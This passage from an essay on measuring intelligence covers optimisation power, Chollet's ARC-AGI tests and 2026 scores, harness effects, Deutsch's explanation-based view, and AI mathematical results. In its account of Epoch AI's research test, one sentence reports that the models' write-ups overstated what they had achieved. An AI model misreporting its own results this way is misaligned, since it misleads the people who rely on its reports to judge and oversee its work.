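Even then, most pairs of agents are likely to resemble A and B more than C and A. If two agents' results were unrelated and ties never happened, one of them would win all of ten tasks in only one of every 512 comparisons, on average. If results are correlated across tasks, as human test scores are, one agent is more likely to win all ten, but a single loss still prevents it. People can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. A ranks above B only if environment 1 has more than six elevenths of the total weight, so everyone who gives it half or less will put B first.

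## Goal achievement per unit of resources, 2008 to 2026

A ranking by goals achieved ignores the resources used to achieve them, however it weights the tasks. A chess program that looked up its moves in a table of the best move for every possible position would play perfectly, and it would earn the same reward under universal intelligence as a player who worked the moves out. So would a program that tried every continuation to the end of the game, although it would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. AIXI also relies on unlimited computation for its top score. Few people would call the table intelligent, and several researchers have tried to include the use of resources in the definition of intelligence.

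### Success in bits

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started with a measure of success that he called optimisation power. He proposed ranking all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counting those at least as good as the one the agent achieved.

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

If all outcomes carry equal weight, achieving the best of 1,024 scores 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. Achieving the fourth best scores 8 bits, since 4 in 1,024 is 1 in 256. The worst outcome scores 0 bits. An agent that picks at random averages about 1.4 bits, so a score of 0 is worse than chance.

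The measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, but it still has a unit, the bit. Each further bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The score therefore depends on what counts as one outcome, which somebody has to decide. Suppose an archer hits the innermost of ten rings of equal width. If each ring is one outcome, she has hit one in ten, which is 3.3 bits. If equal areas count equally, the innermost ring is a hundredth of the target and she has 6.6 bits. A friend who picks the ace of spades out of a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits, which is more than her score by the first count but less than her score by the second.

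Whoever does the counting must also know what the agent wants. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards chosen outcomes, and they call anything that does this work intelligent, however it works inside. For example, the stock market does some predicting, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

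They argue that prediction has essentially one good scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 80 per cent likely, and her score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She can expect 0.80 if she claims to be certain of rain but only 0.68 if she gives her real opinion, so the rule rewards overconfidence. If her score is instead the logarithm of that probability, she can expect the best score by giving her real opinion. Her total is also the same whether she forecasts the sky and the ground as one question or two. Other rules reward honesty, but only the logarithm has both properties.

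Steering has no such rule because the destination is a free choice. A pineapple pizza is a success for someone who wanted pineapple and a failure for someone who hates it. Predictors come to agree as they improve because they are predicting the same reality, but two brilliant generals can steer a war in opposite directions. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some steering skill doesn't depend on the destination, just as a driving instructor can teach people who want to go to different places. But they offer no score for that skill and no way to convert between steering and prediction. The two also aren't always separable, since a good prediction in physics may first require somebody to plan and build an experiment.

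### Dividing by what it cost

Optimisation power alone would still rank the chess table highly. Yudkowsky therefore divided it by the resources used, and described intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser defended the division in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, Muehlhauser wrote, he could achieve far more of his goals, but he doubted that anyone would say he had become more intelligent. The requirement of many domains excludes bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because neither can do the other's task.

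Power and efficiency can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent takes 100 hours to achieve 20 bits, an outcome that only one in a million would match, and another takes one hour to achieve 10 bits, a one-in-a-thousand outcome. The first agent has twice the power, but the second is fifty times as efficient, achieving 10 bits per hour rather than 0.2.

Later bits usually take more resources, so the second agent would not necessarily reach 20 bits in two hours. An agent that tries outcomes at random needs about 1,024 tries to find a 10-bit outcome and about a million to find a 20-bit one. It uses the same method in both searches but gets only 1/512 as many bits per try in the longer one. An agent that makes one random guess and stops averages 1.4 bits per try, more than the first agent gets in either search. The ratio therefore favours agents that stop early, and a fair comparison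 has to fix either the goal or the budget. It also has to specify which resource to count, since one agent may save time and another energy.

Pei Wang avoids the division by defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has a fixed capacity, must handle new tasks at any moment, often against a deadline, and can't assume that its designer foresaw them. Wang argues that a system with enough knowledge and time needs only a fixed procedure to solve a problem. A calculator has everything it needs to multiply, so multiplying takes no intelligence by this definition. A doctor in an emergency ward has neither all the facts nor the time to consider every diagnosis, and has to guess from experience and revise the guess. Wang adds that the definition explains many features of human thought. Forgetting and jumping to conclusions, for example, are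 sensible ways for a limited reasoner to save memory and time, though they would look like faults in an ideal one.

Wang's definition fits ordinary usage better than universal intelligence does, because it excludes both the chess table and AIXI, but it is less exact. Wang considers intelligence a matter of degree and wants a definition to help determine the degree. But "adaptation" has no unit, and the definition gives no rule for ranking a system that adapts quickly to a few things against one that adapts slowly to many.

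### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet counts different resources, namely training data and built-in knowledge. He argues that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like by adding more of either. Good chess is evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing the game and the player must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other things. A chess program's skill, however, may come entirely from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence except that of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

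His measure is skill-acquisition efficiency, the amount of new skill a system gains for the knowledge and experience it receives. Leaving out an average over different courses of training, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [w × θ × GD / (P + E)]

The average covers a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. For each task, θ is the skill level the system reaches and w is the value someone places on that skill. The other three terms are shares of the length of the shortest program that performs the task at that level. GD (generalisation difficulty) is the share that neither the training examples nor the system's built-in knowledge supplies. P (priors) is the share that the built-in knowledge supplies. E (experience) is the share the system picks up as useful new information during training.

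Suppose two systems master a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and 600 of those bits lie beyond what their training examples and built-in knowledge supply. Both systems start with 100 bits of relevant information. During training, one takes in another 100 and the other takes in another 300. With θ and w set to 1, the first scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 3 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The chess table scores 0 because its makers supplied the whole solution, so it had nothing to generalise.

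The formula divides by information, not by computation. Chollet treats efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

Chollet limits the scope to tasks like those people face. Any score needs a scope because of the no-free-lunch theorems, and he argues that human intelligence has one too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through all the dots on a page, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. A fair comparison between people and machines also requires similar starting knowledge. Chollet therefore wants tests that assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which infants have or acquire early. It includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

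So a high score on this measure means, by definition, human-like intelligence. A machine that learned to navigate by echo as easily as a bat would get little credit for it.

### From coloured grids to games without rules

Chollet published a test with his paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to delete everything except the largest shape. Every puzzle has a different rule and typically only two to six demonstrations, which limits experience, while the reliance on core knowledge is meant to keep priors equal. The test reports skill under these limits on priors and experience, which are in the denominator of Chollet's ratio, but doesn't compute the ratio itself.

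ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in the same format, followed in March 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, tried the puzzles on more than 400 people. At least two people solved each puzzle, and the average person solved about 60 per cent of them. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90 per cent on both versions at negligible cost per puzzle, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

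Contest entrants are limited to far less computing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists their budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The contest's best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI without an internet connection, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

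ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 simple games that come with no instructions, not even a goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the baseline. On each level,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. If the person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Squaring penalises trial and error, but it also stretches the scale. A machine that finished every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would score about 8 per cent, and one that needed 1.26 times as many would score 63. The score would be eight times higher for a machine that needed about a third as many actions.

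People solved every game, but the leading models scored below 1 per cent at the launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook one game, about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves looking for a ball and paddle. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent at a cost of around $10,000. Scores then rose quickly. In the table below, the harness is the software that connects a model to the game.

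| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. The median is an easier standard than the baseline. A person who needed 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline player would score 44 per cent, so a score of 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that a model is less efficient than a typical person.

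### One model, two scores

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and maximum effort. She also objects to the widely quoted jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent, because it compares Sol in the standard harness with Astra in the adapter. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

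Defenders of the higher figure can argue that people play with their memories intact, so a test that removes a model's record of its own reasoning underrates the model. That argument seems fair for general-purpose memory, but not for software written for a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's builders knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one. In Chollet's terms, the builders had supplied priors. ARC Prize makes its comparison of companies even-handed by using the standard harness, on which Claude Fable 5.2 led in December. But "the intelligence of Astra" still can't be given a number until somebody decides how much of the surrounding software counts as part of Astra.

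The September results also include a case where the more powerful setting was less efficient. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9 per cent for $18,817 at high reasoning effort and 98.6 per cent for $17,332 at maximum effort. That is about 5.3 points per thousand dollars at high effort and 5.7 at maximum effort.

The gap is much wider when very cheap programs are included. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program without neural networks that solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle attempted, or about 3,800 solved puzzles per dollar. A contest entry that used its whole budget and scored 91.25 per cent would solve about two per dollar, though on different puzzles. Ranking the systems by this ratio would put the program far above the contest entry, despite its much lower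 score.

### Heavy computation and targeted practice

Some early high scores took enormous amounts of computing. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-5.6 later exceeded 90 per cent cheaply, which greatly weakened the reasonable objection that o3's extra points were evidence of a large budget. On ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning can save money. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because the model needed fewer actions to finish the games. The official score counts only actions, so a machine that calculated for a week before each move would score the same as one that made the same moves immediately.

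Targeted training is a more serious problem for Chollet's measure, because it adds to the experience that the test is supposed to limit. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Its developers designed it around the layout of the grids and trained it only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. It solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after just over four hours on one chip, but only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The network used impressively little computing and data, but its skill transferred poorly even to a harder version of the same test.

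Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't prevent practice on thousands of similar games. The published scores show that Astra can work out unfamiliar games in few moves, but not how much prior experience it needed to become able to do so. Chollet's formula has that experience in its denominator, so applying the formula to Astra would require knowing how much of its training resembled the test.

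Chollet treats the recent gains as substantial. In spring 2026 he said any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's results in September, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

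His foundation doesn't consider a perfect score proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its organisers note that closed games with fixed rules lack the open-ended complexity of the real world (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is outside such tests. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

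## Intelligence as integrating knowledge into explanations, 2011 to 2026

ARC Prize wants its next test to require new ideas. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks intelligence consists of creating new ideas, and that the most important ideas are explanations. On this view, a machine could predict well and collect a lot of reward without thinking.

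In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that scientific theories begin as guesses, which people make by altering and combining ideas they already have. People then look for faults in the guesses and use observation to choose between those that survive. Popper called the guessing "conjecture" and the rest "criticism". Both reject the common view that theories come from induction, in which people see the sun rise many times and derive the rule that it always will. For example, nobody could have derived from the dots in the night sky that they are distant suns, because somebody first had to think of a distant sun.

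Deutsch uses the calendar as an example. Before 2000 he had seen years beginning with 19 thousands of times, and never one beginning with 20. If repetition justified predictions, he should have expected another 19 on 1 January 2000. Instead he expected a 20, and that nobody would see a 19 again for 17,000 years. He had observed neither, but expected both because he knew how calendars work.

The example refutes only the crudest kind of induction. Anyone who has seen the years from 1900 to 1999 in order has seen 1910 follow 1909 and 1920 follow 1919, and the same carrying rule gives 2000 after 1999. Solomonoff's predictor would give that rule more weight, because a program that only counts is shorter than one that counts and makes an exception.

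Deutsch has a stronger case when the pattern breaks. In the autumn of 1793, official French documents switched the year from 1793 to Year II because the revolutionary government had adopted a new calendar. No counting rule predicts that, though someone who knew who was in power and what calendars are for might have guessed it. A defender of induction can rightly answer that such a person is using much more past experience, but somebody still has to think of the possibility before experience can count for or against it.

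In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Deutsch makes the same complaint about Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A detective who thinks three suspects equally likely may find a glove and revise the probabilities to 80, 15 and 5 per cent, but no amount of updating will add a fourth suspect to the list.

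### Persephone and the tilted Earth

Guessing is easy, so Deutsch needs a way to tell good guesses from bad ones. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone must return each year to Hades, the god who kidnapped her, and her mother Demeter's sadness makes the world cold. People could have tested this explanation, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. They would have found it false in Australia, where it is summer during the Greek winter.

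But the storyteller could easily have repaired the myth by saying that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself, into the southern hemisphere. Deutsch invents another version in which Persephone escapes and returns every spring to take revenge by cooling the underworld, which pushes its hot air up to us. This version fits the same winters but gives almost the opposite explanation for them. If a myth has five details and each has ten substitutes that would work as well, there are 100,000 equally good myths and no reason to believe any particular one.

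The real explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and gets more direct sunlight. Deutsch calls this explanation hard to vary, because every detail is needed to account for the seasons. The moon can't replace the sun in it, and no change to the tilt would give both hemispheres summer at the same time. The explanation also has what Deutsch calls reach, meaning that it explains things its inventors may never have heard of, such as the midnight sun near the poles.

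*The worldview of David Deutsch*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that being hard to vary is just a form of simplicity, since it means having no redundant parts. It adds that this form of simplicity is more subjective than program length. Deutsch denies that he is recommending simplicity, pointing out that "Demeter did it" is very simple but also very easy to vary.

The myth is short as an English sentence, but it wouldn't shorten a program that had to reproduce a century of temperature records, because every temperature would still have to be entered separately. Including the Earth's tilt would save many bits. Program length is therefore another reason to reject the myth, and it can be measured in bits. But it doesn't capture everything Deutsch wants, because the program could store a formula for the temperatures and leave out the Earth, the sun and the tilt, much as a network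 predicted planetary orbits without Newton's law.

### A threshold instead of a scale

Deutsch's 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, defines people by their ability to create new explanations and counts any true AGI as a person. He argues that apes lack this ability, so the information needed to produce it must lie in the small genetic difference between them and us. He thinks a single idea could separate today's programs from AGI.

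On this account, a mind either can create explanations or can't. Computers have a similar threshold. A machine that only adds can't run a chess program no matter how fast it is, but a machine with a small set of basic operations can run any program that fits in its memory. Such machines differ in speed and memory, but with enough time and memory they can all compute the same things.

Deutsch claims the same for minds. Brains are general-purpose computers, so a human brain could carry out any computation that an AGI or an extraterrestrial could, given enough time and memory, and technology can supply more of both. People who can create explanations still differ in speed, memory, knowledge and interests. Speed and memory can be measured on ratio scales, but neither measures intelligence in Deutsch's sense, because a mind that ran a thousand times faster might just produce more bad ideas.

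He accepts that people differ in what they achieve, and wrote in the 2012 essay that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. He denies only that such a person can understand things that others never could.

Deutsch's argument from computers is not enough to show that people can understand everything an alien can, since it applies to laptops too. Someone with unlimited paper could work through an alien's thoughts one operation at a time without understanding any of them. His conclusion also requires a theory of the software that creates explanations, which by his own account nobody has.

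### The village idiot and the twins

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people, asking whether the village idiot could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Patel cited a survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip.

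Deutsch replied that brain damage can impose such a limit, but that a quarter of the population can't have defective hardware. He said the rest lack knowledge, or a reason to acquire it. He compared this to learning a language. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn, while his relatives, who had to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak.

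Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. He put the correlation between their IQs at 0.8; the Minnesota study reported about 0.7 in 1990. Deutsch answered that the real cause could be something researchers haven't thought to control for. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might be unknowingly responding to a feature identical twins share, such as an aspect of their appearance.

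This reply is poor by Deutsch's own standard, because an unknown feature that causes an unknown kind of treatment is about as easy to vary as Demeter's sadness. A more definite version would be testable, since unrelated people who look alike should then also have similar IQs. The psychologist Nancy Segal has studied pairs of unrelated look-alikes and found that their personalities were hardly more similar than those of strangers, but she did not compare their IQs.

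He made a better reply in passing. Genes can supply software as well as hardware, and inborn software can change. If a gene makes children enjoy puzzles, twins who have it will practise more whichever family raises them, and so get similar scores, but a child without it could still learn. The twin studies therefore show that genes matter, but not that some people have reached a limit.

Suppose one student would need two years to master quantum computing and another would need two hundred. Deutsch can say that both are able to understand it, but Patel can reply that only one of them ever will, which is the difference that matters to an employer or to the student. The time someone needs to reach a given explanation is a quantity with a true zero, so it provides a kind of scale for comparing people. But each subject has its own scale, so combining them into a single measure again requires deciding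 how much weight to give each subject.

Patel also asked about a cat that opens a door by jumping from a countertop onto the handle, which it has never seen done. The jump looks like a small conjecture followed by a test. If animals have this kind of limited creativity, humans might just have more of it, and intelligence would be a matter of degree. Deutsch attributes the cat's behavior to its genes, which he says contain a program sophisticated enough to handle door handles as well as branches. He thinks a cat could do this and still be unable to tell a story or form an explanation. That is possible, but it's hard to think of anything a cat could do at a door that he would count as evidence against his view.

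### Search with a target and without one

Many AI researchers regard creativity as a search through possible ideas, guided by experience of which kinds of idea have worked before. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on learning from rewards, describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system produces different options, tests them and keeps the ones that work. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton says that ordinary text generators produce variety but can't evaluate which of their new outputs are good. But he credits some systems, including AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Claude Code, with true creativity because their output is tested, for example by whether they win a game or whether a program runs.

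Sutton's steps are close to Popper's, and the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch calls the quest for understanding a search through a space of ideas, but he objects that this search has no fixed target, because goals are ideas too and the search changes them. Chess programs improved because their designers confined them ever more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A thinker can decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or to invent a different game.

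The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes "LLMs can't jump", a position paper by the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy. He thinks language models can't invent a new kind of cause, though he grants that they can spot patterns, derive consequences and pick the likeliest of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. Models learn from the gap between prediction and observation, and before Einstein's general relativity there was hardly any gap. Newton's theory failed only in a tiny shift of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that minimised error would also have proposed an unseen planet.

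However, there was an error to find, because Newton's theory of gravity contradicted special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. Gravity acts instantly at any distance in Newton's theory, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Deutsch notes in his book that a problem can arise without any observations. A machine that searched for contradictions between well-supported theories would have had this one to work on in 1907, though it would still have needed a good idea to resolve it, as physicists did.

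### Scoring how well knowledge fits together

If intelligence lies in integrating knowledge, perhaps one can measure that integration without measuring creativity. Philosophers have proposed two ways to measure it, although they designed both to judge theories rather than minds.

Philip Kitcher argues in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) that science explains by deriving many facts from few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus rules for filling them. Newton's followers, for example, would list the forces on a body, apply the laws of motion and derive its path. They used this same pattern for planets, tides and pendulums, which had needed separate accounts before. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns and has more stringent rules for filling the blanks.

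Kitcher needs stringency to exclude arguments like "God wants this to happen, and whatever God wants happens, so it happens." This pattern explains nothing because any event can replace "this," so it can yield any conclusion. Deutsch's complaint about the Demeter myth is similar.

His account gives a clear ranking in some cases. If two theories use equally stringent patterns, the one that derives more conclusions from fewer patterns ranks higher. But if one theory derives 20 conclusions from three patterns and the other derives 12 from two less stringent ones, someone has to decide how to weigh the number of conclusions against the number and stringency of the patterns. The conclusions are also hard to count. The times of sunset in Athens over a year could be one conclusion or 365.

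Paul Thagard went further and wrote a program. His *Explanatory Coherence* (1989) describes ECHO, which gives every hypothesis and every piece of evidence an activation between −1, for rejection, and 1, for acceptance. A positive link joins a hypothesis to whatever it explains, and a negative link joins hypotheses that contradict each other. Evidence also gets some support of its own, because people have observed it. At each step a proposition adds up its neighbours' activations, multiplied by the weights of the links, and moves up or down, while a fixed share of its activation decays. With a decay rate of 0.05 it finally settles at

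a = n / (|n| + 0.05)

where n is its total input.

The seasons are a small example. Suppose the weights are 0.04 for an explanation, −0.06 for a contradiction and 0.05 for the support each piece of evidence gets by itself. The evidence is that Greece has a winter every year and that Australia has its summer at the same time. The Earth's tilt explains both facts, while Demeter's sadness explains only the first, and the two explanations contradict each other. The activations settle at 0.565 for the first fact, 0.587 for the second and −0.15 for Demeter's sadness. The tilt's input is therefore 0.04 × (0.565 + 0.587) + 0.06 × 0.15, or 0.055, and its activation is 0.055/0.105, or 0.52. The other rows below change what the program receives.

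| Input | Axis tilt | Demeter's sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Greek winters and Australian summers | 0.52 | −0.15 |
| The same, but Demeter now sends the warmth south | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| First row, plus "two priests dreamed of Demeter weeping" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| First row, plus the two dreams as separate items | 0.22 | 0.54 |

In the second row, the storyteller has added the hypothesis that the warmth goes south. This explains the Australian summer only in combination with Demeter's sadness, so ECHO halves the weight of the link from each hypothesis to that fact and adds a half-weight link between the two hypotheses. This penalty for extra assumptions keeps the tilt ahead of the myth. Even so, an arbitrary repair has moved the myth from rejection to partial acceptance, whereas Deutsch would say the myth is a bad explanation because it is so easy to repair.

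The last two rows contain the same information, but writing the dreams as one sentence produces a tie, while writing them as two makes the myth win easily. The score depends on how somebody divides the world into propositions and judges what explains what, which is most of the work a mind would have to do.

Thagard applied ECHO to real disputes, such as the one between Lavoisier's theory of oxygen and the older theory of phlogiston, and it selected the theory that scientists came to accept. This is decent evidence that coherence matters in science, though Thagard already knew which theory had won when he coded the propositions. Coherence is also a flawed measure of intelligence, because a person with a few false beliefs that fit together well can be more coherent than a scientist with many true but loosely connected ones.

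### A counterexample without a reason

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said that AI was not yet truly creative. He said it could perhaps prove a claim it was given, but could not come up with a new conjecture or theory (Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026)). The mathematical results of the following months were impressive, but they test one of these two abilities more than the other.

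The first case is the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. It concerns rules that move points, such as the rule that sends each point (x, y) of a plane to (x + y², y). This rule sends (1, 2) to (5, 2), and subtracting the square of the second number from the first always undoes it. The rule bends the plane without changing areas. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it scales area near each point, is therefore 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that, in any number of dimensions, if a rule built from sums and products has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant, another rule of that kind undoes it.

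On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. He gave a polynomial map in three dimensions that has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant but no polynomial inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with proof software the same day. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with raising the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that helped to find the map.

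Anyone can confirm the counterexample by calculation without knowing why it works. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao tried to understand it in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute-force search. Something must therefore have guided the search, but we can't tell from this whether it was an explanation or a feel for promising formulas.

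Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation for its answer, and try to supply one. A rule of this kind is a sum of terms such as x²y, each multiplied by a number. The paper shows that a few simple properties account for which terms appear. It could not account for the numbers and leaves that as an open problem, so in July the result was true but only partly explained.

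A proof can also establish a truth without explaining it. To prove that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, one can check the formula for n = 1 and then show that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. This proof is valid, but one must already have the formula to use it. Another approach is to pair the numbers from 1 to 100, 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Most people feel that this second argument shows why the formula holds.

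That distinction matters for the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two similar quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each has about 2.4 billion billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Researchers had worked on the question since the late 1970s. In his post *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity specialist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important in computational complexity so far that year.

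This is stronger evidence of explanatory ability than a counterexample. One example can refute a conjecture, but a proof of impossibility has to cover every shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. It must rest on some general property that the permanent has and every efficient computation lacks, and such a property looks much like a reason why the theorem is true. Both companies also released versions for the proof checker Lean, which can confirm that each step follows but not that a reader will understand why the theorem is true.

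Humans posed both problems, so neither result bears on Hassabis's claim that AI can't form its own conjectures. Mathematicians value new concepts and good questions at least as much as proofs, but judging a concept or question takes far longer than checking a proof. Patel's *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, covers how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

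### A method that two models failed to invent

The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to devise an AI training method that performed as well as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about their ability to invent.

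The models in this test had the ingredient Sutton says is missing, because they could run a training method and see how well it worked. They still didn't find a good one, which suggests that their conjectures were weak. Their criticism was weak too, since their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found much the same with work that is harder to score. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. A companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, says the agents lacked creativity and judgement, among other things, and treats both as current limits that better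 training might remove.

These small tests of a few models don't show that AI can't create explanations, but they fit badly with a simple threshold. Fable 5, which scored 2 per cent on Epoch's task, is the model Alpöge had used less than three months earlier to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Deutsch could say that it was below the threshold both times, and that finding the counterexample took no explanatory knowledge. In a talk at Cambridge he held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*. But if a model can refute, without creating an explanation, a conjecture that had stood for 87 years, then explanation covers less of what people admire in mathematicians than his definition suggests.

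### What would convince Deutsch

Sam Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch accepted this as a test of general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the exchange to 24 September 2025.

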